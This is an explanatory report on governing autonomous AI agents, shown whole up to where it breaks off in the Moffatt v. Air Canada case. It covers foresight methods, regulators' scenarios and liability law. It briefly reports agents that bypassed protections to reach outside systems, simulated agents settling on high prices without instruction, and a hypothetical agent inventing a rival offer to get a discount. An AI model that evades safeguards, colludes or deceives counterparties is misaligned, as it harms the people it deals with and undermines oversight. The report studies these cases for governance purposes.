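# Governing Autonomous AI Agents: What Foresight and Horizon Scanning Can and Cannot Anticipate

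## What an AI agent is and why governing one in advance is hard

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions in other software or in the physical world, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. For example, an agent given a folder of receipts and told to claim them back will read each one, fill in the form, submit it, and deal with whatever the expenses system sends in reply. "Agentic AI" covers AI that works in this way, whether as a single agent or as several that interact. Neither term has a settled meaning. The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* that EU law does not define "AI agent". The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has no separate category for agents, but they will typically count as AI systems under it.

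Governing AI agents means deciding what they may do, checking that they stay within those limits, and settling who is responsible when they do not. This is hard to do in advance, partly because nobody can list beforehand everything an agent will do on a given task. It is also hard because the effects of any new technology tend to become clear only once many people depend on it.

### How an agent works

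Suppose the purchasing manager at a kitchen cabinet maker tells an AI agent to order 20,000 hinges for delivery within the month, on the best terms it can get. The agent compares suppliers, agrees terms with one supplier's AI sales agent, and pays. Each step is a delegated action, which is an action that an agent carries out on behalf of a person or organisation.

The agent works in a loop. It gathers context, such as stock records, last year's orders and the firm's list of approved suppliers. It chooses an action, say asking four suppliers for a quote, and carries it out. Then it observes the result, for example that one supplier has no stock and another offers 4 per cent off for payment in advance, and adds this to the context for its next choice. The loop runs until the order is complete or the agent needs to ask a person something. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study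 for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it has such a loop. An ordinary purchasing program can also compare prices and pay, but it follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, draws the same distinction in *Trustworthy agents in practice*, which defines an agent as a model that decides for itself how to reach the user's goal instead of following a fixed script.

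That model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, including plans and commands. The model only produces text, so surrounding software turns that text into actions and feeds the results back. Engineers often call this software the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the layer through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and affects things outside itself. Others call it "scaffolding", or use the two words for different parts of the same layer. The harness can also include rules, such as a requirement that the agent flag any expense above a hundred dollars.

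Tools are the services that the agent can use, such as email, a supplier database or a payment system. Memory holds what the agent has done and learned, but it is not always reliable. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, keeps the current conversation in a limited working space and condenses it when the space runs out. Anthropic warns in *How Claude Code works* that instructions from early in the conversation can then get lost. A purchasing agent with similar memory could lose the instruction "never pay before delivery" during a long negotiation. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to put lasting rules in a separate file.

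The cabinet firm can make its agent far more dangerous by connecting it to a second bank account. Doing so doesn't change the model, which is the subject of most policy debate.

### Why two runs of one task can differ

An AI agent given the same order twice may carry it out in different ways. A language model picks each next word partly by chance from a range of likely ones, so the same request can lead to different first steps. The differences then grow, because the model bases each step on the results of earlier ones. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call the resulting sequence the execution path, and have seen paths that run from a handful of steps to thousands. An agent with three reasonable choices at each of ten steps has 59,049 possible paths. One run of the hinge order might go straight to last year's supplier and finish in six steps. Another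 might find a cheaper firm abroad and start negotiating over customs duty, which the manager had never thought about.

This variety makes agents useful, so engineers cannot simply remove it, but it leaves a tester with no single behaviour to approve before the agent starts work. Rules about single actions can also miss harm that comes from a sequence of actions. Kaptein and colleagues point out that reading a database is harmless, but reading it and then emailing someone outside the company may be a leak. The hinge agent is allowed to look up the highest price the firm will pay and to write to suppliers. If it tells a supplier that price, the firm loses its bargaining position even though the agent has broken no rule. The paper contains no experiments, but one such case is enough to show that a list of permitted actions cannot rule out this kind of harm.

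Governing an agent is harder still when it deals with a supplier's agent, because the firm can inspect, restrict or switch off only its own. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments by the rules that the two sides share: one organisation may govern every agent, several may join a common framework such as a marketplace with terms of use, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. The cabinet firm is somewhat ahead of current practice. In mid-2026 the same researchers found that most companies kept agents to internal work that staff or software could check, or to narrow customer-facing jobs, and rarely connected agents to one another on purpose.

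### Levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how far an agent decides and acts without a person's approval. In the UK, the regulators of competition, finance, data protection and communications work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Its foresight paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) distinguishes five levels of autonomy. The right-hand column below applies them to the cabinet firm.

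| Level | What the system does | At the cabinet firm |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Responds to the request of the moment, with no memory, initiative or outside actions | Turns a supplier's price list into a table |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps, uses approved tools and proposes next moves, but leaves their execution to a person | Finds three suppliers and drafts an order for the manager to send |
| Operator | Handles a bounded piece of work from start to finish once a person authorises it, then reports back | Places and pays for the hinge order |
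| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, but needs approval for high-impact decisions | Reorders when stock runs low, and asks before signing a year's contract |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help, perhaps under a budget limit and an off switch | Runs all purchasing within an annual budget |

The hinge agent is an operator. In March 2026 the DRCF still called the top two levels largely theoretical.

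A level on this scale is a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates autonomy from "action-space", the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. An agent that plans freely but can only read price lists has high autonomy and a small action-space, while one that can transfer all of a firm's money but must ask before every transfer has low autonomy and a large action-space. For IMDA, the risk depends on both, and on whether anyone can undo the action. Claude Code, for example, can restore a file it has edited but cannot undo changes to outside systems, such as a payment to a supplier. An agent may also compare offers, accept terms and pay almost at once, and the DRCF expects this speed to make it harder for users to follow what is happening.

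### Who stands behind an agent

Several parties are involved in the hinge order. The developer trained the model. The system provider made it into an agent by adding tools, memory and permissions, and sells it as purchasing software. The cabinet firm is the deployer because it uses the agent in its own business, and the purchasing manager who gives the instruction is the user. Affected third parties outside this chain include the chosen supplier, a competing supplier that the agent wrongly passes over, and the family whose kitchen arrives late.

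The labels vary from one document to the next. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues use "system deployer" for the company that builds and operates the system around the model, roughly what this report calls the system provider. One company can also hold more than one role. OpenAI, for example, may both develop a model and run the service that connects it to tools, while another business adds the interface and the instructions. IMDA has since split the middle of the chain further, into those who supply a platform for agents and those who build the finished system on it.

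The white paper uses a hypothetical example to show why the chain matters. A user asks an agent to buy what she needs to bake a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and she notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company that built the assistant could have made it ask before buying, the user could have done the shopping herself, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can therefore blame the others. A rule to prevent such purchases could place the duty on any of the four, and there is no obvious party that can see the whole chain. For example, the developer of the hinge agent's model has probably never heard of the cabinet firm, and the firm doesn't know how the developer trained the model.

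### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The older difficulty is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still change it, but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge's example was the motor car (retold in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not have foreseen the trouble with air pollution and leaded petrol. Now that the trouble is obvious, changing course is very hard.

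*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that young technologies are still changing and that their effects become evident only as people deploy them widely and build them into social and economic life. Established technologies are hard to change because so many other things have come to depend on them. In its first month with the agent, the cabinet firm could switch it off and go back to the telephone. Three years later, its suppliers may sell mainly through agents of their own, two experienced buyers may have left without being replaced, and the accounting software may be set up for orders in the agent's format. One advantage of software over cars is that a developer can alter a model for all its customers within days. That helps if the model is faulty, but it does not replace the buyers who left.

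The pacing problem is that law moves more slowly than technology. It is separate from Collingridge's dilemma, in which even a parliament that could legislate overnight would not know what to enact. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) observes that laws that take several years to pass struggle to keep up with what they regulate, and this would be true even if legislators knew the technology's effects. A Lawfare article describes the resulting choice as one between premature regulation and endless study, and premature regulation as the more damaging. Guidance can move faster than statute, though it does not bind anyone as a statute does. IMDA, for example, published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June.

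Collingridge doubted that better prediction would solve the dilemma, so he advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, so that they find mistakes quickly and repair them cheaply, and to keep other options open so that nobody depends on a single technology. Genus and Stirling complain that many later writers cite the dilemma but skip this advice. Croy did engage with it, and found a gap. The ability to correct mistakes costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires predicting how frequent and serious the mistakes will be. People in 1908, for example, could not have budgeted for measuring dirty air if they could not foresee it.

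The objection seems right, but it weakens the advice less than Croy suggests, because some effects are easier to predict than others. Croy grants that the effects of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car were in 1908. Purchasing agents look more like the electric car. Firms have delegated buying to employees and brokers for centuries, so overspending, fraud and mistaken orders are all foreseeable. It is much harder to foresee what will happen to prices when thousands of purchasing agents bargain with thousands of sales agents.

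### Looking ahead, and four views of what to do

Foresight is an attempt to use such partial knowledge. It is the organised study of several possible futures in order to prepare for them. Ojanen and colleagues describe its aim as helping institutions adapt and steer, not predicting the future with certainty. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change, including weak signals, which are ambiguous signs whose importance is not yet clear. A scenario describes one possible future, with no probability attached, so that planners can test their plans against it. A forecast is a dated prediction, usually with a probability, that anyone can later check.

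There are four competing views on how much to rely on foresight and horizon scanning. Supporters want governments and firms to look for coming changes in what agents can do and prepare responses before they arrive. Others would rely on existing law, arguing that contract, consumer protection, data protection and liability rules already apply to whoever uses an agent, whatever the agent turns out to be able to do. Advocates of monitoring want tools that work without a forecast. They would build action logs, which record what an agent did and on whose authority, and intervention points, where someone can check, block, stop or reverse an action. A fourth group would limit autonomy in advance, keeping certain decisions and permissions from agents until someone has shown that it is safe to hand them over.

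## The case for scanning ahead and preparing early

Before a regulator can introduce rules for AI agents, it has to study the agents, consult the public, draft the rules and train the people who will enforce them. If it begins only when complaints come in, firms will already depend on their agents, which makes the agents harder and more expensive to control, as Collingridge's dilemma describes. Supporters of scanning want the regulator to do as much of this work as possible before then. The UK's Government Office for Science says in *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies* that officials who spot change earlier have "more time to respond".

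The case for scanning ahead and preparing early does not depend on predicting the future. In *Steering AI's Future*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) write that the objective is "not to 'get the future right'". They want policymakers to consider a wider range of developments than they otherwise would. In *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, Zable and Verhulst (2026) say the same of their own study, which describes changes already under way without assigning them probabilities.

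Considering a possible future can help regulators even if they don't estimate how likely it is, because it can reveal unwritten assumptions behind many rules. Consumer rules, for example, are often based on the assumption that a shopper sees the price and terms before paying. A regulator can imagine agents that compare, accept and pay within a second, and ask what it would do if that assumption failed. Some preparations are also useful in almost any future. An inspector who can read an agent's action log will be useful whether agents turn out to be brilliant or mediocre. Other preparations make sense only in one particular future, and no regulator has the resources for all of them. Choosing among these requires judging which futures are likelier, so supporters of early preparation can't avoid prediction entirely.

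The OECD's 2024 *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* gave this approach a structure and aims to help governments "anticipate and get ahead of governance challenges". Science|Business, a research policy news outlet, described this as a shift from the 1990s and 2000s, when governments left new technology more to the market and scientists' curiosity.

The OECD approach has five parts, and scanning belongs to only one of them. Governments agree on the values that should guide a technology, as the OECD's members did for AI in 2019. They use foresight and horizon scanning to gather intelligence about where the technology is heading. They involve the people it affects, and Perset and colleagues advise doing so only while the answers can still change the decision. They write rules that they can adapt, perhaps after a trial in a "sandbox", where firms test products under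 a regulator's supervision. Finally, they cooperate across borders.

How a government applies the five parts depends on how mature the technology is. The OECD explains that the risks and benefits of quantum computing are still rather speculative, whereas AI already has some rules, so the work there may consist more of filling gaps and coordinating. AI agents are harder to place, because the law on AI is fairly well developed but there is little experience with agents.

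### How a scan works

Suppose a competition authority wants to prepare for widespread use of purchasing agents like the cabinet firm's. In *The Futures Toolkit*, the Government Office for Science groups foresight methods under three questions: what is changing, what it means for our futures, and what to do now. In practice, the authority would go through five steps.

Horizon scanning starts by collecting signals. Perset and colleagues distinguish sentinel monitoring, which searches news, social media and research for weak signals, from real-time monitoring, which follows events as they happen. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor does some of both by using machine learning to find and classify AI incidents in the world's news media. It misses incidents that journalists don't report.

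The authority might note that one hinge supplier has stopped taking orders by telephone. It might also note several laboratory experiments that the DRCF has collected, in which AI agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to. The supplier's change did happen, but it may mean nothing. The experiments are much better documented, but the markets were simulated, so no real customer paid the higher prices.

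Another way to collect signals is to ask people. Zable and Verhulst brought together 19 senior practitioners in two workshops in 2025 and 2026 to discuss how AI is changing access to data. They kept the opening question broad to allow for unexpected answers, and they got some. One concerned a navigation app in Taiwan that showed drivers an accurate countdown to the next green light. The company behind the app had never had access to the official timing data, which was on protected government networks. It had worked out the timing from where vehicles stopped, so an official who watched only for leaks of the protected data would have missed this.

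The next step is to sort and rank the signals. Workshop participants asked what was driving each development and whether it would last, then looked for counter-examples in their own work. Zable and Verhulst kept the signals that came up in both workshops and from several kinds of institution, merged those that overlapped, and dropped those that seemed peculiar to one organisation, which left seven. An OECD expert group listed 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 possible risks and 66 possible policy responses, then set priorities among them.

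Requiring agreement is a sensible way to filter out noise, but it can filter out weak signals too, because the first sign of a change may reach only one participant. It also favours topics already in the news. Zable and Verhulst admit that experts tend to converge on current concerns and defer to high-status colleagues, and that good facilitation reduces these tendencies but does not eliminate them.

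The authority then builds scenarios. A common method is to pick two uncertain and important factors and combine the high and low ends of each, which gives four futures. The authority might choose the share of business purchasing that goes through agents and the number of companies that supply those agents. In one of the four futures, nearly every cabinet maker in the country buys its hinges through the same provider's agent.

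The authority can now test its existing powers against each scenario, which foresight specialists call policy stress-testing. In the single-provider scenario, would anyone notice if the agents stopped bargaining hard? Could the authority demand their action logs? Does competition law cover a pattern of prices that no human agreed to? If the answer to any of these questions is no in three scenarios out of four, the authority has found a gap worth closing early.

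The last step is to assign follow-up so that the authority acts on the gaps it has found. Each gap needs someone to deal with it, a date, and an early sign for that person to watch for.

### Asking experts in rounds

The Delphi method is a way of consulting experts anonymously so that the most senior ones don't dominate. A researcher sends a questionnaire to a panel, summarises the answers, sends the summary back, and asks again. Experts whose answers are far from the others' can change their minds or defend their answers. The traditional form continues over several rounds and aims at a consensus or a forecast. A variant called the Policy Delphi is used to map disagreements and options on questions with no single correct answer.

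Ojanen and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi on European AI governance in mid-2024 and published it in December 2025. They invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round, which asked how likely and how desirable various developments were, and 19 answered the second, which focused on policy options. Twelve people answered both rounds, so the panel had 29 members, one in seven of those invited.

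In the first round, 81 per cent of the expert panel thought a pacing problem likely or very likely over the next ten years, with AI developing too fast for governments and leaving gaps in regulation. Strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade was considered desirable by 86 per cent of the experts, but likely by only 28 per cent.

The most useful result for a regulator is that, for keeping the AI Act from going out of date, the panel ranked enforcement resources above technology-neutral wording and sandboxes, in which EU lawmakers have put much faith. Eighty-four per cent said it was important to give the authorities enough resources to enforce the Act, against 61 per cent for a technology-neutral definition of AI, which avoids tying the law to particular technical solutions, and 50 per cent for national sandboxes, which came last of six options. Foresight wasn't one of the six,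 although some experts commented that the European AI Office, which helps to enforce the Act, should also have a mandate for horizon scanning. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that anticipatory governance needs both foresight and the capacity to enforce.

The numbers should be treated with some caution because industry supplied only two respondents in the first round and one in the second. With so few, it is unsurprising that 80 per cent of the panel opposed continued reliance on self-regulation. Ojanen and colleagues think the finding on enforcement is more reliable, because companies also want legal certainty. Unlike in a usual Delphi study, the researchers reported the first round back to the panel only in general terms and let new people join for the second, to hear more points of view. The study is therefore closer to two linked surveys than to a Delphi in which experts reconsider their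 answers, so we can't tell from it whether anyone would have changed their mind after reading the others' reasons.

### The ICO's four futures

Two official UK exercises have applied foresight specifically to AI agents. The first came in January 2026 from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The ICO looked two to five years ahead and used scenarios, a new approach for its reports on emerging technology, because developers were moving so quickly.

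The ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI* uses this method. Its staff began with factors that might speed or slow the progress of agents, such as computing costs, investment, companies' fear of being left behind and their hope of saving on wages. They then chose two axes, capability and adoption. Each could plausibly end up high or low, and each would greatly affect the ICO's work.

| Scenario | Agents in use | Where harm comes from | Work for the ICO |
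|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce, simple agents (low capability, low adoption) | Mostly experiments and demonstrations, with people checking the results | A few conspicuous failures, some of them where staff use agents without permission | Some complaints and data breaches |
| Just good enough to be everywhere (low capability, high adoption) | Built into shopping, banking and public services, where they often make mistakes | Errors and careless deployment, including in finance, law and healthcare | Constant demand to intervene |
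| Agents in waiting (high capability, low adoption) | Reliable and custom-built, but held back by cost, public distrust or missing liability rules | Misuse of agents that work well | Few cases, but complex ones, no two of them alike |
| Ubiquitous agents (high capability, high adoption) | On sale in marketplaces like app stores, and dealing directly with other agents | Agents that work as intended but intrude on people's privacy | Routine involvement in highly complex investigations |

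The kind of harm depends on the scenario. Where mediocre agents are everywhere, people suffer from mistakes, such as an agent sending a customer's file to the wrong address. Where excellent agents are everywhere, an agent may cause harm by doing exactly what its user asked, such as collecting everything it can find about a neighbour. Accuracy tests would help with the misdirected file but not with the neighbour. Staffing needs also depend on the scenario. A large complaints desk would suit a world of mediocre agents, while "agents in waiting" calls for a few specialists who can take apart an unfamiliar system.

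Other preparations are useful in all four futures. The ICO found that an agent's design matters a great deal to data protection: which data and tools it can reach, whether it has a clear purpose, and whether anyone can monitor or stop it. A regulator can ask about these things without knowing which future it is in. The ICO also intends to track adoption rates, but official figures could understate the use of agents, because in both low-adoption futures it expects employees to use them without their employers' knowledge.

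One weakness of the grid is that its capability axis combines autonomy, reliability, range of tasks and several other qualities, which the ICO concedes may not improve together. The ICO also assumes that people will have made some progress in controlling agents in the high-capability scenarios, since organisations want reliable technology and are already working on it. That is a fair expectation, but scenarios are meant to cover what planners do not expect, and the grid leaves out agents that are highly capable and poorly controlled.

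### Four regulators and the same scenarios

The ICO's scenarios cover only data protection. The DRCF, which includes the ICO, reused them for its paper of 31 March 2026. In workshops, specialists from all four DRCF member regulators examined each scenario for "synergy", where regulators' powers overlap and they could share work, and "friction", where their demands seem to conflict and someone has to decide which prevails.

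An example in the paper shows how easily one agent can involve all four regulators. A large retailer deploys an assistant that recommends products, arranges refunds and applies discounts. If it decides on its own who gets credit, the ICO may require meaningful human involvement. If it recommends insurance, it may have to follow Financial Conduct Authority rules. The Competition and Markets Authority may take an interest if the assistant obstructs refunds or steers customers away from rivals' offers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is the least obvious of the four, and the retailer might not expect its rules to apply. If the assistant searches other shops' websites for an out-of-stock item, it might count as a search service under the Online Safety Act, and the provider would then have to assess the risk of users encountering illegal content.

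In autumn 2025, the DRCF also sought input from industry, academia and civil society, and held roundtables in London and Edinburgh. Several respondents also saw a conflict between the human control that data protection law requires and the automation that makes agents attractive. Ten days after the foresight paper, the DRCF (2026) published the main points that firms had made. Firms said that agents already act much faster than the firms' processes for checking them. They discussed releasing new abilities in steps and monitoring them in real time, so the foresight work also produced an argument for monitoring agents in use. They also suggested that a user's permission should expire when the task is done. For example, an agent looking for a mortgage would lose its authority once the user has a mortgage.

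The scenarios' own contribution is harder to judge. The workshops and the call for input found that data protection and cybersecurity matter at every level of capability and adoption, which is the kind of result scenario work should produce. But the DRCF arranged its conclusions by subject, under headings such as governance and competition, and didn't list which overlaps and tensions came up in which scenario. Readers therefore can't see whether a problem is urgent in all four scenarios or only in one.

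The paper does assign follow-up, mostly further study. For 2026/27, the DRCF planned new scans of consumer robots, everyday consumer life in the near future, and how people will interact with digital services. The Financial Conduct Authority was to report on how AI might reshape retail finance from 2030. The ICO had the most concrete task, a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, for which it invited evidence about agents.

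### Why scans may change little

Palmås, Benner and colleagues (2026) want more foresight, but in *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* they criticize much of it as narrow. They say that experts scan within their own discipline, concentrate on markets and competitive advantage, and look no further than the next funding cycle or political mandate. The public rarely takes part, and the exercise ends up as an add-on, such as an obligatory section in a grant proposal. Palmås and colleagues attribute this to institutions that reward quick results and seldom reward reflection. They are writing about technological research, not about regulators, and they give no figures for how many scans fit their description, so it is worth checking whether the two British exercises do.

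The record on narrowness is mixed. The DRCF brought four regulators together to look beyond a single field of law, but it left out wider social and environmental effects because they fall outside its members' remits. That would exclude the loss of the two experienced buyers whom the cabinet firm never replaced.

The criticism that the ICO looked only five years ahead is weaker, because five years is a long time for a technology that changes as fast as AI agents, and a detailed scenario for 2040 would be mostly invention. The definition of horizon scanning in the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* does refer to issues "beyond the Parliamentary term", which in the UK is at most five years. But the short horizon matters chiefly for slow effects, such as the gradual loss of skills in firms that delegate their buying.

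The separation from decisions is a more serious problem. The DRCF warns readers not to take its paper as an indication of current or future policy, and the ICO says that its scenarios are not guidance. Such disclaimers make sense, because officials will discuss gaps in their own powers more freely if no company can quote their words as a commitment. But the disclaimers also mean that nobody has to act on the findings. For example, the ICO calls adoption an important metric, but doesn't say in its scenarios what level of adoption would lead it to act.

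Supporters reply that these are faults in how institutions use foresight, and that institutions can correct them. Palmås and colleagues would introduce foresight while the agenda is still open, protect its funding, include the people affected, and record disagreements. They would also combine scenarios with data-driven predictions to help institutions choose among futures, since scenarios alone leave that choice open. The OECD's framework similarly treats intelligence about the future and adaptable rules as parts of one system. The ICO's code of practice could become a working example if its drafters test each provision against the four scenarios.

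A regulator could go further with little extra effort by giving every scenario a sign that it is coming true, an official to watch for that sign, and a response that the official has authority to start. This would also make the work easier to judge. A scan that makes no predictions can't be judged on accuracy, but anyone could check whether the response was ready when the sign appeared.

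## The case for relying on existing law

A cabinet firm that orders 20,000 hinges must pay for them once they are delivered, whether it ordered by letter, by telephone or through an AI agent. The duty to pay falls on an organisation and follows from an outcome, the delivery of the goods, regardless of how the firm decided to order them. Those who would govern AI agents through existing law argue that most legal duties work this way. If they are right, governments can hold a company responsible for what its agent does in 2028 without having to predict what agents will be able to do by then.

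### Why a general duty needs no forecast

A general duty avoids part of Collingridge's dilemma. The cabinet firm owes its suppliers and customers the same duties on the agent's first day as three years later, so it has a reason to be careful from the start. A court decides what those duties required only after something has gone wrong, when it can examine what the agent did.

The judgement about risk also falls to the people with the most information. Suppose the agent saves the firm £50 on every order, but one order in a hundred goes wrong and costs a supplier £8,000. The expected loss is £80 an order, which is more than the saving. If the firm has to compensate the supplier, it will add a check or go back to ordering by telephone; otherwise it will carry on. The court doesn't need to know these figures in advance. The firm does, but it only has to forecast how often one agent will spoil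 its own orders, and it can start to estimate that from its own records.

This reasoning fails when the harm is larger than the firm can pay for. A cabinet maker worth £1 million has little more reason to guard against a loss of £50 million than against one of £1 million, since either would ruin it. Insurance can cover the shortfall, but only if an insurer can price the risk.

General duties are also hard to dodge. An Act about "AI agents" would have to define them, and a company could then design its product to fall outside the definition. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU law from which UK data protection law derives, states that protection should be "technologically neutral" for this reason.

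American lawyers took the same approach to contracts in 1999, when they drafted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has since adopted. It provides that two "electronic agents" can make a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. The drafters had simple ordering programs in mind, but their commentary added that such programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to interpret the definition to cover that change. A hinge order agreed between two AI agents is therefore probably a valid contract in most of the United States. This took some foresight, but the drafters only had to notice that programs might become autonomous and leave room for that in the law.

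### What UK regulators said in October 2026

UK regulators took this position publicly in autumn 2026. On 8 October the ICO announced that it was looking into recent tests of AI agents. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that the ICO had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, after reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

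The same announcement gave some evidence that existing law can change what developers do. Ten developers, including Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, had changed how they handle personal data, or had promised to, after the ICO examined their practices. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) describes the developers' commitments to explain more clearly how they train models on personal information and to make it easier for people to exercise their rights. Still, the ICO had not imposed any penalties or found anyone in breach, and it has yet to check that the developers keep their promises.

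The ICO also opened a call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, describes a 37-page document with six themes: data security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose limitation, and lawful processing. Under each theme the ICO set out the problem, what it already expects of organisations, and what it still wants to know. One open question is who counts as the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. If the hinge agent stores the names and telephone numbers of suppliers' sales staff, the cabinet firm is probably the controller, even though nobody there told the agent to keep them. The ICO will use the responses to inform its planned statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

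On 30 October all four members of the DRCF followed with a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It explains how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents, which act for consumers, and what each regulator is doing. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, summarises it as a reminder that the law still applies to AI agents, especially to companies that offer them to consumers. Together with Nevinson's remark, this means a company is as responsible for a highly autonomous agent as it is for a simple one.

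Two of the regulators have also set out what this means in a particular field. On 9 March the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on consumer law for businesses that use AI agents, along with a policy paper. TLT's *Agentic AI* describes both. If an agent's results break consumer law, the business must promptly correct how the agent works. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* notes that the CMA considers this especially important when the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable ones. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court.

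The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) examines language models and agents in online advertising, including agents that shop on a consumer's behalf. The ICO organised its legal analysis under headings such as accountability, user choice and proportionate use of personal information, most of which could also apply to cookies.

### Which doctrines could reach an agent's act

Regulators enforce only part of the law. People who lose money or are injured usually have to bring their own claims, which in England, Canada and most of the United States would rest on agency, contract, negligence, vicarious liability or product liability. The details vary by jurisdiction, and courts have decided few cases about AI agents.

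In agency law, an agent is a person whom someone else, the principal, has authorised to act for them. An outsider who wants to hold the principal to a deal must show either that the agent had authority or that the principal led the outsider to believe so. An AI agent is not a person in law, so courts may apply these rules only by analogy, or may treat the software as a tool through which the firm acts. Both approaches would often lead to the same result for the hinge order. If the cabinet firm has honoured the agent's earlier orders, it can't escape a £9,000 order by revealing that it had privately set the agent a £5,000 limit.

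Someone suing for breach of contract must show an agreement, a breach and usually a loss. Judges ask what the parties' words and conduct would have meant to a reasonable person, so it doesn't matter if nobody at a firm thought about an order its AI agent placed. If the agent orders 200,000 hinges instead of 20,000, the firm must generally take them or compensate the supplier, unless the supplier knew the order was a mistake.

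That exception is harder to apply when the supplier is using software too. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led one company's trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. Because a program cannot know anything, most of the judges asked what its programmer had known when he wrote it. They found that he had not known of a mistake, and the exchange lost. Their approach suits a program whose responses are all fixed in advance by a programmer, like the one in this case. It fits an AI sales agent less well, because the agent's developer does not write out its steps and knows nothing about hinges.

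Suppose instead that the agent orders hinges that are too weak, and a cupboard door falls on a child. To win a negligence claim, the family must show that the firm owed the child a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable firm, that this caused the injury, and that such an injury was foreseeable. The case would probably depend on whether a reasonable firm would have checked the hinges' load rating before fitting them. Negligence law is much less useful to the competing supplier that the agent wrongly passed over, because courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss when the parties have no contract.

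Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer took every care. The claimant must show that the wrongdoer was an employee or something close to one, committed a legal wrong, and did so in close connection with the job. An AI agent meets none of these conditions as the law stands, since only a person can commit a legal wrong. The doctrine does cover the purchasing manager, so the firm is liable if she carelessly switched off the agent's check on load ratings. Extending the doctrine to AI agents would help claimants a great deal, because they could then win without showing that a human was careless.

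Under product liability, the family must show that the cupboard was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury. They need not show that anyone was careless. They could sue the cabinet firm as the manufacturer without mentioning its AI agent. Their rights would be the same if an experienced human buyer had chosen the hinges, which makes this case a strong example for relying on existing law.

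Some duties, however, depend on what a person knew or agreed to. Suppose the agent invents a cheaper rival offer to get a discount. The supplier can't sue for deceit unless someone at the firm knew that the offer was false or didn't care whether it was true. Under English law, a supplier that entered the contract could still claim damages under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, unless the firm proved that it had good reason to believe the offer was real. The gap in competition law is wider, because that law mainly prohibits coordination between companies and the abuse of a dominant position. If real agents settled on high prices, as some have in simulated markets, their owners might not have broken any rule as long as the agents had no contact with one another.

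### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its AI comes from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. He asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the date his ticket was issued, even if he had already travelled. Its reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims made after the journey.

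Moffatt paid C$1,640.36 for flights both ways and applied for a partial refund within a week. Air Canada refused. After he sent a screenshot of the conversation, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered him a C$200 coupon, which he turned down. He claimed C$880, the difference between what he had paid and the bereavement fare an employee had quoted him by phone.

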